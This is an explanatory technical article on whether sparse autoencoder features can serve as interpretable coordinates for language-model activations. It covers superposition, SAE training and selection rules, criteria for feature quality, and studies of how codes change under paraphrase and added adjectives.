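# When sparse autoencoder features can serve as interpretable coordinates

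## What does it mean to use sparse autoencoder features as coordinates?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a short list of active features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks by their internal computations, train SAEs mostly on language models. They use the features as coordinates by describing the model's state with the few active features and their values instead of thousands of raw numbers. According to *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), researchers use these coordinates to inspect computation, to build explanations out of several features and to change what a model does. Whether these uses are sound depends on what the features are, which the training method determines less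 fully than the word "coordinates" suggests.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token at each layer. The entries of this vector are already coordinates in the ordinary sense, and in some layers each entry is the output of one unit, called a neuron. Language models can rarely be explained in the simplest way, by saying what each neuron responds to. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to such unrelated inputs polysemantic.

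The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network represents more concepts (properties that people can name, such as "Arabic text") than its activations have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a tiny network trained to compress five inputs into two dimensions and recover them. When the inputs were often active, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When inputs were zero 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

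Overlap has a price, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, computes for the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, and one measures concept 1 by projecting the activation onto its direction, the reading is 1 + cos 72° = 1.31 instead of 1. In general, for directions wᵢ of length one and strengths sᵢ,

reading of concept i = sᵢ + the sum, over every other concept j, of (wᵢ · wⱼ) sⱼ.

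Absent concepts add nothing to the sum, so the interference stays small as long as few concepts are present at once and their directions are nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces can hold many such directions, since the number that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The case is less secure for real language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that superposition remains a hypothesis, that neurons can be polysemantic without it, and that methods like the SAE can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a small example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. A model has one on/off neuron and four equally frequent, mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the model has to guess among three tokens on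 the other inputs, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two inputs, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose that activations really are sums of a few directions out of many. One can then try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations, a problem that mathematicians call dictionary learning. The SAE is a fast approximate method for it. Write x for an activation with n entries and m for the dictionary width, the number of features. Usually m is much larger than n: *DECODE* (2026) gives 16,384 to 262,144 features as the typical size. The encoder computes one score per feature with a matrix E and an offset e,

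a = Ex + e,

and a selection rule turns the scores a into feature values z, most of them zero. The decoder adds up what the active features contribute:

x̂ = c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ.

Each vᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, which stays fixed after training, and c is a constant offset. The value zᵢ changes from input to input, and the full list of values z is called the code. L0 is the average number of non-zero values in a code, and the difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

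In its standard form, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the sample:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ).

The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the sum of values, known as the L1 penalty, rewards sparse codes. The number λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but that number does not change when an active feature's value changes slightly, so it would give gradient descent no signal. With the L1 penalty, an SAE could halve every value and double the length of every direction, which would cut the penalty without making the code sparser. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the decoder directions at length one. The penalty also makes the values too small, a distortion called shrinkage. For a single direction and a true strength s, the expression (s − z)² + λz is lowest at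 z = s − λ/2 rather than at z = s.

Three selection rules are common, and they can make different features active. The last column shows the result of applying each rule to the same four scores.

| Rule | Value of feature i | Code for the scores (3.0, 0.4, −1.2, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | The score if it is positive, otherwise 0 | (3.0, 0.4, 0, 0.9) |
| TopK, with k = 2 | The score if it is among the k largest, otherwise 0 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0.9) |
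| JumpReLU, with every threshold at 1.0 | The score if it exceeds the feature's own learned threshold, otherwise 0 | (3.0, 0, 0, 0) |

TopK does not require an L1 penalty because k caps the number of active features. Barez and colleagues find that k is commonly set between 32 and 150. JumpReLU lets the number of active features vary from input to input. Neither rule shrinks the values it keeps.

These equations don't give features a meaning. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a feature as a number that the SAE computes and a concept as a quality that an input may or may not have. They call a feature interpretable when its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Researchers have to check for that correspondence after training.

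### More directions than dimensions

On a street map, every point has exactly one pair of north-south and east-west coordinates, and that pair locates it completely. An SAE code is neither unique nor complete. An SAE has more feature directions than the activation space has dimensions, so a given activation usually has infinitely many exact or near-exact codes, and the encoder returns one of them. The directions are not perpendicular, so projecting an activation onto one of them also picks up contributions from features with overlapping directions. Feature values cannot be negative, so a direction and its opposite need two features. The code also misses part of the activation. In the largest SAE study Anthropic published in 2024, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the coordinates.

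The same activation can have many exact codes. For example, if a two-dimensional dictionary contains the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2, the activation (1,1) has the code (1, 1, 0) using the horizontal and vertical directions, and (0, 0, √2) using the diagonal alone. Both codes have zero reconstruction error, as does every mixture (1−t, 1−t, √2·t) with t between 0 and 1, so the choice among them depends on the sparsity penalty. The diagonal code is sparser than (1, 1, 0) by both the sum of its values (about 1.41 rather than 2) and the number of active features (one rather than two).

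Suppose (1,0) stands for "green" and (0,1) for "circle", so that the diagonal stands for "green circle". If one later part of the model uses only colour and another uses only shape, the code (1, 1, 0) describes the variables in use, while the sparser code represents a combination that no later part uses. If the model instead has a part that responds specifically to green circles, the diagonal may be the better description. The activation is (1,1) in both cases, and the loss is the same. TopK with k = 2 would not settle the choice, since it allows both codes and both reconstruct the activation perfectly.

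Trained SAEs can learn combinations of concepts instead of the individual concepts. Demian Till, in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the L1 penalty would favour merging concepts that often occur together. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on a network with a two-dimensional hidden layer. Each example combined one property from each of two pairs, such as a colour and a shape. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonal directions, which represent combinations of properties, and changing the learning rate or the penalty did not reliably prevent this. Even when 75% of the examples contained only one property, the SAEs recovered the directions for individual properties only some of the time.

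This is close to a worst case, as Anders and colleagues recognise. Two sets of two properties yield only four combinations, the same as the number of properties. With larger sets, the combinations outnumber the properties and each becomes rare, and they expect SAEs to find the separate properties. Sparsity can even favour separate features. For example, if two sets have nine properties each and three from each set are present at once, separate features need six active entries, while features for pairs need nine.

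Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without sparsity, one could rotate a code that reconstructs well into another that reconstructs equally well, so no set of coordinates would stand out. Classical theorems show that if the codes are exactly sparse and the combinations of active directions are varied enough, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its entries. But Levine points out that concepts in a network's activations tend to occur together, which violates the theorems' assumptions. Zhao concludes that an SAE provides a useful candidate coordinate system whose scientific standing researchers still have to test.

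### From a dictionary to an explanation

The idea of explaining language models this way owes much to two studies from Anthropic. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations to decompose the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. They looked most closely at one with 4,096 features and argued that its typical feature was interpretable. They proposed that such a decomposition is useful if people can describe when each feature is active, its downstream effects fit that description, and the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does.

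Eight months later Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Their three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, though about 65% of the features in the largest never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to errors in code, sarcasm or deception. Raising a feature's value could push the model's output towards the feature's apparent concept, and Anthropic used the bridge feature to make a chatbot that brought the bridge into every reply. Templeton and colleagues called their set of features incomplete and said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether it faithfully captured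 the model's computations.

A coordinate explanation typically has the form "the model answered X because features A and B were active". The only part that is easy to verify is that A and B had non-zero values on this input. The explanation also implies that the descriptions of A and B are correct, that the answer would have changed had their values been different, and that the two together account for the answer, with the other active features and the reconstruction error making little difference. The training loss tests none of these further claims, because it measures only reconstruction and sparsity, not the features' effects on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, since those effects can then serve as an independent check.

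To estimate how much each feature contributed, researchers often use a first-order approximation. If y is the score that the model gives to its answer, then

change in y ≈ the sum, over features i, of (∂y/∂zᵢ) × (change in zᵢ).

Zhao recommends treating the result as a shortlist for experiments, because larger changes alter the later computation. The decoder adds the features' contributions together, but later layers can make two features reinforce or suppress each other, so their combined effect on the output may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

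### The strong feature hypothesis

Much work with SAEs fits what critics call the strong feature hypothesis: everything a network computes with is a direction, each direction has one meaning that a person can understand, and a large enough catalogue of directions would therefore describe the whole computation. If the hypothesis is false, this work has a more basic problem that better training would not fix. The weaker claim that some concepts correspond to directions has good support. Barez and colleagues cite simple linear classifiers that detect many concepts in activations, and experiments in which adding one direction changes behaviour as intended. They also list counterexamples to the strong hypothesis, and mention the argument that features may be by-products of a network's circuits (the connected parts that carry out a computation) and need not always exist as separate objects.

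The critics take some of their examples from ordinary programming. A loop counter has an exact role in a program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a language model contained such a variable, a researcher who looked at the texts on which it was active might find no common theme. Another example is a chess program that prefers one move to another after searching hundreds of positions ahead. The preference results from the whole search, and there may be no internal quantity that represents the reason for it. A larger dictionary of features would not help, and it can obscure structure that a smaller one shows. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a large enough dictionary can instead have a separate feature for each of the nine coloured shapes.

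*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, also argues that decomposing activations in isolation is likely to find features that capture the activations' statistical structure and miss the features that the model's own computations use. There may not even be a single set of coordinates that suits the whole model. For example, activations might represent a thousand animals through fifty attributes such as size and furriness. A circuit that needs an animal's size is simple to describe in terms of attributes, but describing it with a dictionary of animals takes a thousand small connections. A circuit that stores a fact about cats can read the same activation, but it is simple to describe with the dictionary of animals and complicated to describe in terms of attributes.

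Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign of something beyond any one network. Most explanations don't require settling this question. The claim that a feature helped produce an answer requires only that the feature have the effect its description predicts, which an experiment can check. But someone who finds nothing dangerous in a list of a model's features, and infers that the model contains nothing dangerous, must assume the stronger hypothesis that models are made of features.

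## Which properties must the features have before an explanation can be written in them?

Suppose a language model labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and a researcher explains one negative label by saying that a "disappointment" feature and a "high prices" feature were active. The field has no standard list of properties that features must have for such an explanation to hold. This section gives working definitions of four properties, each of which rules out a different way for the explanation to go wrong.

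Semantic continuity means that small changes in meaning produce small changes in the code, and that a feature's value rises and falls with the strength of its concept. Without it, an explanation may hold for one sentence and fail for a paraphrase. If "the food was disappointing" activates the disappointment feature and "the meal was a letdown" activates a different one, the researcher gets two explanations for what may be one process. If the feature takes the same value for mild and bitter disappointment, it can't explain why the model is more confident about the bitter review. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues argue that meaning usually changes smoothly over a text, while SAEs often find features that are noisy or tied to particular tokens.

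Partial interpretability means that enough of the features in use have descriptions that pass a test, and that the researcher measures and reports the rest. Suppose 40 features are active on the review and ten of them have tested descriptions. If those ten account for 90% of the model's score for "negative", the explanation is nearly complete. If they account for 20%, the same list looks just as convincing but omits most of the cause.

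A feature is behaviourally relevant if changing it changes the model's output in the way the feature's description predicts. A model can represent a concept without using it for the task. For example, a model classifying a review might represent disappointment but base its label on the phrase "two stars". Removing the disappointment feature would then not change the label, and an explanation citing that feature would name a correlate of the label rather than its cause.

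An SAE has sufficient capacity if its dictionary is wide enough, and enough features can be active at once, to represent the concepts the explanation needs. If no feature represents sarcasm, a sarcastic review may activate a "praise" feature, and the active features won't show why the model labelled the review negative. The missing information may be in the reconstruction error, or spread over features with other descriptions. An SAE that keeps only the 32 largest scores for each input also can't give separate features to 40 relevant concepts in that input, however wide its dictionary is.

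### The Atomic Interpretable Unit framework

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) derive a different list of properties from the purpose of explanation. Attribution methods measure how much each unit (a word, a neuron or a feature) contributes to a prediction, but a person can learn very little from even an accurate measurement. Their example is the word "Socrates" in the textbook argument that Socrates is mortal. If the method finds that this word contributed, the model may have responded to the name, its role as the subject of a premise, the pattern of the argument or just the capital letter. Patches of pixels work better as units in simple image models because a patch usually shows part of one object and has only a few related interpretations.

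The framework has a set of concepts that matter for the model's behaviour, such as objects, grammatical roles and patterns of reasoning, and a set of interpretable units to which a researcher assigns credit. For an SAE, these units are the features. A unit is atomic if the researcher does not divide it further within the chosen explanation. Ideally, features and concepts match one to one. Zhang and Wang break this ideal into conditions on two mappings, from features to concepts and from concepts to features. A mapping is injective if it never sends two things to the same target, and surjective if it reaches every target.

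| Criterion | Where it comes from | What it demands | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | Features to concepts is injective | No two features for one concept | Similarity of decoder directions |
| Completeness | Features to concepts is surjective | A feature for every concept | Reconstruction error |
| Monosemanticity | Concepts to features is injective | No feature for two concepts | Automated interpretation |
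| No dead units | Concepts to features is surjective | No feature without a concept | Share of features that almost never fire |
| Sparsity per input | Limits of a human reader | Few features active at once | L0 |

Sparsity needs its own justification because the mappings do not imply it. A dictionary could match concepts perfectly and still have a thousand features active on one input, and nobody could use an explanation with a thousand terms.

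The mappings also imply that the criteria can all hold only if the dictionary's width equals the number of concepts. With four concepts and three features, either some concept has no feature or some feature covers two concepts. With three concepts and four features, either a feature goes unused or two features share a concept. The number of concepts depends on the level of detail one chooses, since "dog" may be one concept or a few hundred breeds.

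Notation that maps each feature to exactly one concept presupposes the monosemanticity that researchers want to test. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating a concept as the set of inputs it applies to and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. These sets can overlap in any way. In the paper's illustration, three features are active on all tigers, and one of them is also active on cars. Someone looking for features that respond to tigers would find that one, but would learn about the cars only by checking what else activates it. What looks like a mixture of tigers and cars may even be a single pattern that people have no word for.

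In this scheme, combinations of features can also represent concepts. For example, two features that each have several meanings may be active together only on tigers. A dictionary of ten features could distinguish up to 55 concepts if each concept used one or two features (10 single features plus 45 pairs). Counting one concept per feature can therefore understate how many concepts a dictionary can express, though Zhang and colleagues caution that different combinations do not necessarily pick out different inputs.

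The usual measures are only proxies for the criteria. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to completeness in the earlier example, where a single "green circle" direction reconstructs the activation perfectly without showing "green" as a separate variable. The redundancy measure has better support. Zhang and Wang treat two features as redundant when the cosine similarity of their decoder directions is at least 0.7. Over 95,206 pairs, features with more similar decoder directions tended to have more similar descriptions (a rank correlation of 0.42).

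Redundancy can also change which feature appears in an explanation. In an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on the small language model Pythia-160M, one feature was active on definite articles and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample, they fired on 316 and 57 tokens respectively, but on only seven together. Yet their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activation raised the score of the same target word by about the same amount (0.56 and 0.61). An explanation would therefore include one feature or the other depending on the sentence's grammar, even though the two do much the same thing. Zhang and Wang call this pattern feature sharding. In their benchmark of more than 600 SAEs, they also score features separately by how much of the code each takes up.

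The five criteria do not include behavioural relevance. Zhang and Wang describe them as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, which also depends on whether and how later layers use a feature in the given context.

### Useful features and faithful explanations

The difference between a meaningful feature and one that the model uses is central to Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They separate four outcomes that are easy to confuse:

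- Recoverability: the SAE finds the structure that produced the activations. Researchers can check this directly only where they know that structure, as in synthetic data.
- Semantic interpretability: a feature's description makes predictions that tell it apart from other features.
- Mechanistic faithfulness: the explanation identifies computations that the original model uses.
- Behavioural utility: the features help with a stated task, such as detecting or steering something.

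These outcomes may coincide, but none guarantees another. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them twice, for interpretability by how well descriptions predicted when features were active, and for usefulness by how well the features steered the model. The agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.30 on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). This means that for two of the SAEs picked at random, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship disappeared when the researchers steered only with features that strongly affected the model's next-token predictions.

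Successful steering does not establish mechanistic faithfulness either. Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the activation is three numbers, (h₁, h₂, h₃), and the model's output is h₂ + h₃. Input A gives the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from h₃. Copying A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 into B changes B's activation to (1, 1, 0) and its output to 1, the same as A's. The edit takes its information from h₁, which the output ignores, and writes it into h₂, which is zero on both inputs. It leaves h₃ unchanged, so matching A's output does not show that this direction accounts for the original difference in outputs.

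Ablation can also make a feature seem unused when the model normally uses it. If the model has two routes to the same answer, removing a feature from one of them may change nothing.

### Comparing a dictionary with known features

These properties are hard to check, partly because nobody has the correct features to compare with. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) proposes starting from a task whose relevant variables are known. In this task, the language model GPT-2 Small has to finish a sentence that introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeats one of the names, as in "John gave a book to". The correct next word is the other name, "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of them comes first. A supervised dictionary computed from sentences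 labelled with these attributes then serves as a benchmark for SAEs.

They proposed three tests:

- Sufficiency and necessity: they replaced activations with their reconstructions and measured how much performance fell. They also took the reconstruction out, leaving the average activation plus the reconstruction error, and compared the damage with that of keeping the average alone.
- Control: they looked for small sets of features to exchange so that the model behaved as if an attribute had been different. The search ignores descriptions, so it does not penalise a dictionary that divides the task into other concepts.
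- Interpretability: they checked whether features correspond to the attributes and affect the output accordingly. A description scores well if it applies to most inputs on which the feature is active (precision) and the feature is active on most inputs to which the description applies (recall).

The supervised features did well on all three. The SAEs found interpretable features but gave less control over the model, even when Makelov and colleagues trained them on the task's own sentences. When two attributes mattered, the SAEs tended to learn only the one with the larger magnitude, even if the difference was slight. They also often split attributes with two values into many features that had no clear interpretation.

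This comparison is more informative than a reconstruction score because the supervised dictionary is proof that a better set of features exists for the same activations. But the comparison requires already knowing which variables the task depends on, and SAEs are most attractive when nobody knows them.

### What the lists leave out

Interpretability and some form of completeness recur across the published lists. Zhang and Wang cite an earlier list by Leask and colleagues (2025), who asked whether SAE features are unique (the same in every run), complete and atomic (indivisible), and found evidence against all three. Barez and colleagues discuss dead, duplicated, absorbed, split and unstable features, and the possibility that the data may not determine a single dictionary. Zhao asks whether a feature has coherent examples and meaningful counterexamples, and whether editing it changes behaviour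 as predicted. Partial interpretability is a weaker requirement than monosemanticity throughout the dictionary, and sufficient capacity requires completeness only for the concepts that a particular explanation needs.

None of these criteria requires continuity. Lamsiyah and colleagues use the phrase "semantic continuity", but for a property of the texts that a proposed experiment would vary. The five criteria treat a concept as either having a feature or lacking one, so they would allow a "disappointment" feature whose value jumped up and down at random whenever disappointment was present. Zhang and Wang's test for monosemanticity comes closer, because a language model must use a feature's description to rank three texts by how strongly they activate the feature. This checks the order of one feature's values, but not whether two similar texts receive similar codes.

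An explanation as a whole can fail even when its features have all four working properties, so the features must also be additive, meaning that their separate effects sum to their joint effect. Suppose that removing "disappointment" lowers the score for "negative" by 2 points, and removing "high prices" also lowers it by 2. Removing both might lower it by 4, but it might lower it by only 2 if the effect requires both features together, or by 5 if each can partly replace the other. The researcher can credit each feature with 2 points and add them up only if removing both lowers the score by 4.

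The features must also be stable, which means each one still represents the same thing after researchers retrain the SAE or fine-tune the model. Otherwise an explanation may reflect an accident of one training run, and researchers can't use the features to compare two versions of a model.

Features can also lose the required properties on new data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must meet. One is that no feature is active only when another is. A "poodle" feature that fires only alongside a "dog" feature breaks this rule, so changing one of them would improve the training objective. Dorrell explains feature splitting and absorption as consequences of the objective, so they need not reflect anything about the model. Real SAEs meet the conditions on their training data but increasingly fail them as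 the test data become less similar to it. Showing that a dictionary has the right properties on web text may therefore be weak evidence that it has them on medical records.

### Different claims need different properties

Few uses of an SAE need all six properties. Searching for unknown concepts in data is the least demanding use. To learn what makes headlines popular, for example, researchers can train an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, pick the features that predict clicks and have a language model describe them. Peng and colleagues point out that researchers can then label the headlines directly for the described concept, without using the feature. These labels could reveal that the feature missed half of the relevant headlines. Behavioural relevance doesn't matter for this use, because the question is about headlines, not the model. Capacity still matters, because researchers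 can't discover a concept that the dictionary lacks.

Errors in a feature matter more for prediction, because the result is computed directly from the feature's value. A feature that doesn't activate on some paraphrases will produce wrong predictions for them. But a predictor doesn't have to be a cause, and it needs a description only if someone wants to know why it works. Peng and colleagues also note that a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. Lamsiyah and colleagues accordingly recommend starting with a supervised classifier on the original activations when the target is known.

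Steering requires behavioural relevance but not faithfulness. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 in the three-number example would be a good steering tool, although it is useless as an account of how the model normally works. Additivity matters when one changes several features at once. What counts as an improvement depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one study that strengthens the features for a language to make a model answer in it, and another that removes such features so that a search system can match texts across languages.

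An explanation of a mechanism requires the most properties. The properties in the table follow from the arguments above, and its two evidence columns summarize the grades that Lamsiyah and colleagues give to different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Properties it needs most | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| This feature marks a concept we did not know to look for | Partial interpretability, capacity | A label based on selected examples | The description survives hard counterexamples and does not fit similar features |
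| This feature predicts an output | Continuity, capacity, stability | A correlation in the training data | Success on new data, with equally supervised baselines and checks for confounding |
| Changing this feature steers the model | Behavioural relevance, and additivity for several features | A few selected successes | Comparison with equally tuned methods, including side effects and persistence |
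| The model gave this answer because of these features | All six | Features active together, or changes in behaviour without controls | Controlled changes in meaning, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways |

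## Do similar inputs receive similar feature values?

Semantic continuity combines three requirements, and a dictionary can meet one while failing the others. A feature's value should rise and fall with the strength of its concept. Texts with similar meanings should receive similar codes. Within a text, the code should change gradually while the topic stays the same and shift when the topic changes.

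### Measuring the three kinds of continuity

To test the first requirement, researchers can have people rate how disappointed the writer of each review sounds, then compute the rank correlation between the ratings and the values of a "disappointment" feature. The correlation is 1 if both put the reviews in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. *ConceptScope* (2025) describes a version for images. It sorts the images on which a feature is active into 100 groups by feature value, then correlates each group's average value with its average similarity to the name of the concept. The similarity comes from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. This version is lenient because averaging hides the variation within each group, and leaving out the images on which the feature is inactive hides the cases where it should have been active.

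The simplest way to compare the features of two texts is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If each text activates 40 features and they share 30, the overlap is 30/50 = 0.6. This measure ignores feature values, so a feature that falls from 0.01 to 0 counts as much as one that falls from 5 to 0. The distance between the two vectors of feature values, ‖z − z′‖, accounts for the size of each change. Researchers can also measure the sensitivity of a single feature, which is how often it stays active when a text is paraphrased.

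Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, measure the third kind. For each feature i that is active somewhere in a text, they compute

the largest value, over tokens t, of |zᵢ(t) − zᵢ(t−1)| / ‖x(t) − x(t−1)‖,

and average the result over features and texts. Lower scores mean smoother features. The division allows for the fact that a code should change more when the activation does. A feature that never changed would get a perfect score, so smoothness is not enough to show that a feature tracks a topic.

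### Jumps caused by the selection rule

Suppose an SAE computes scores of 1.00 and 0.99 for two features, and a small edit to the text raises the second score to 1.01. The effect of this 0.02 change on the code depends on the selection rule.

| Rule | Code before | Code after | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1.00, 0.99) | (1.00, 1.01) | 0.02 |
| TopK, with k = 1 | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 1.42 |
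| JumpReLU, with thresholds 0.50 and 1.00 | (1.00, 0) | (1.00, 1.01) | 1.01 |

Under TopK, an explanation would name a different feature after the edit. Under JumpReLU, the second feature jumps from zero to 1.01, because a feature's value is either zero or above its threshold. ReLU allows any positive value, so a feature can increase gradually from zero.

The reconstruction may change much less than the code. If the two decoder directions are perpendicular, the TopK reconstruction also moves by 1.42, but if their cosine similarity is 0.9, it moves by only 0.45. A good reconstruction score therefore does not rule out jumps in the code.

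Near-ties of this kind are common in trained SAEs, as Li (2026) shows in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*. Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each pair covering two neighbouring layers of a small language model. Setting one active feature at the earlier layer to zero changed the set of active features at the later layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When the set changed, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code, and the value of a typical one moved 5.7 to 10.1 times as far as its score. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5% of the squared change. Reducing a feature by 10% instead of setting it to zero changed the active set in 19% to 25% of cases.

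These jumps seem to come more from the SAE than from the model. When Li decoded the changes in the code back into activations, the features that had switched on or off produced a larger change than the actual change in the model's activation.

ReLU prevents jumps but still allows steep changes. Suppose two decoder directions are one degree apart. An activation of length one along the first has the code (1, 0), and one along the second has the code (0, 1). The activations are 0.017 apart and the codes are 1.41 apart, about 81 times as far. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the L1 penalty alone doesn't limit this ratio as directions become more alike. Adding a penalty on the squared values, with weight λ₂, limits the distance between two codes to 1/√(8λ₂) times the distance between their activations. This result applies to the best possible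 codes. A ReLU encoder applies one matrix and sets negative values to zero, so its codes can't change this steeply unless its weights are very large. They may be smoother than the best codes but less accurate or less sparse.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove in *Priors in Time* that a tight limit on the number of active features also causes switching. A fixed set of K features can reconstruct only activations that vary in at most K independent directions. If the activations near a point vary in more than K directions, an accurate SAE has to use different sets of features for neighbouring points. This matters especially for concepts arranged on curves.

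### Paraphrases and related concepts

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found the same weakness when they reworded texts. They trained TopK SAEs of increasing size on GPT-2 and checked whether the features active on a text stayed active on its paraphrases. Across these sizes, features that fire on at least half of all inputs stayed active more than 95% of the time, while rare features, which fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active only 59% to 65% of the time. How far a feature's score was above the cutoff for being active was a good predictor of whether it would stay active. Of the features nearest the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest above it.

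Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival rate of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though a larger k leaves room for borderline features and improved reconstruction. With a larger k, the scores around the cutoff were closer together, so a small change could reorder them. Dictionary width made almost no difference. Huang and colleagues then trained SAEs to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase, which raised the survival rate by 8.83 percentage points. Some features should drop out, such as a feature for a particular word that the paraphrase removes.

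In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), altering the context or the wrapper around a prompt changed the set of active features more than either of two local edits to the text itself.

Closely related concepts may share no features. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) compares words for water and weather with matching temperatures, using an SAE with about 16,000 features. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features, and neither did "steam" and "105 °C". "Ice", "hail", "snow", "frost" and "sleet" each shared one feature with their temperatures, the same general feature for seasonal weather and winter clothing. These pairs aren't synonyms, so the result isn't strictly a failure of continuity. But the model represents the two groups of concepts as related, and someone comparing only their active features would have missed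 that.

### Adding adjectives to a noun

If a sparse autoencoder's code works like a list of properties, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should activate some new features and leave the "shovel" features active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*.

They began with synthetic activations, made by adding up known directions. They trained ReLU SAEs on these, then compared the features active when two concepts were combined with the union of the features active on each concept alone. The two sets mostly matched, with a Jaccard overlap typically between 0.8 and 1.0. In larger simulations, with up to 5,000 concepts in 1,000 dimensions, the match was poor when the SAE had far fewer features than there were concepts, and it improved sharply as the number of features grew. The sets also matched for wide enough SAEs when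 the known directions came from the decoder of an SAE trained on a real model. SAEs can therefore combine concepts in the expected way when the activations are sums of independent directions.

Natural text gave a different result. Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences in which a noun gains up to five compatible adjectives, put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …", and compared the features active on the noun. They used SAEs for eight language models with up to 27 billion parameters. Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the bare noun were inactive on the same noun in the longer phrase. The losses grew with the number of adjectives, but the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. With a single adjective, the loss rate levelled off at around 50% in the deeper layers.

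Bolik and colleagues looked for an explanation in four ways:

- They applied the same SAE to earlier layers. In one small model, Gemma 3 270M, up to about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun. The model may therefore have already used some of the information that seems to be missing.
- They examined the scores of these features. In the same model, about 80% had scores near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative, so most had faded and were not actively suppressed. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, almost all were negative.
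- They considered feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. This should be less common in Matryoshka SAEs, whose training requires smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one to reconstruct the activation too. But these SAEs showed broadly similar losses.
- They added random combinations of feature directions to the noun's activation to see whether interference alone could switch features off. In some layers of the Gemma models this caused losses of a similar size, but it did not reproduce the increase with depth.

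The last of these controls is hard to interpret because it added random vectors as long as the activation itself, while an adjective may change the activation much less. The design may also overstate the losses. A feature counts as lost when it falls to zero, however weak it was before. The bare noun follows "a", while the noun in the longer phrase follows an adjective, so a feature that responds to the preceding word should change. That would fit the finding that the first adjective matters most. As the study points out, a TopK SAE can't keep every old feature if it adds new ones. But the losses also appeared in SAEs without a fixed number of active features, so a researcher who finds a feature for "shovel" can't assume it will be active on "yellow shovel".

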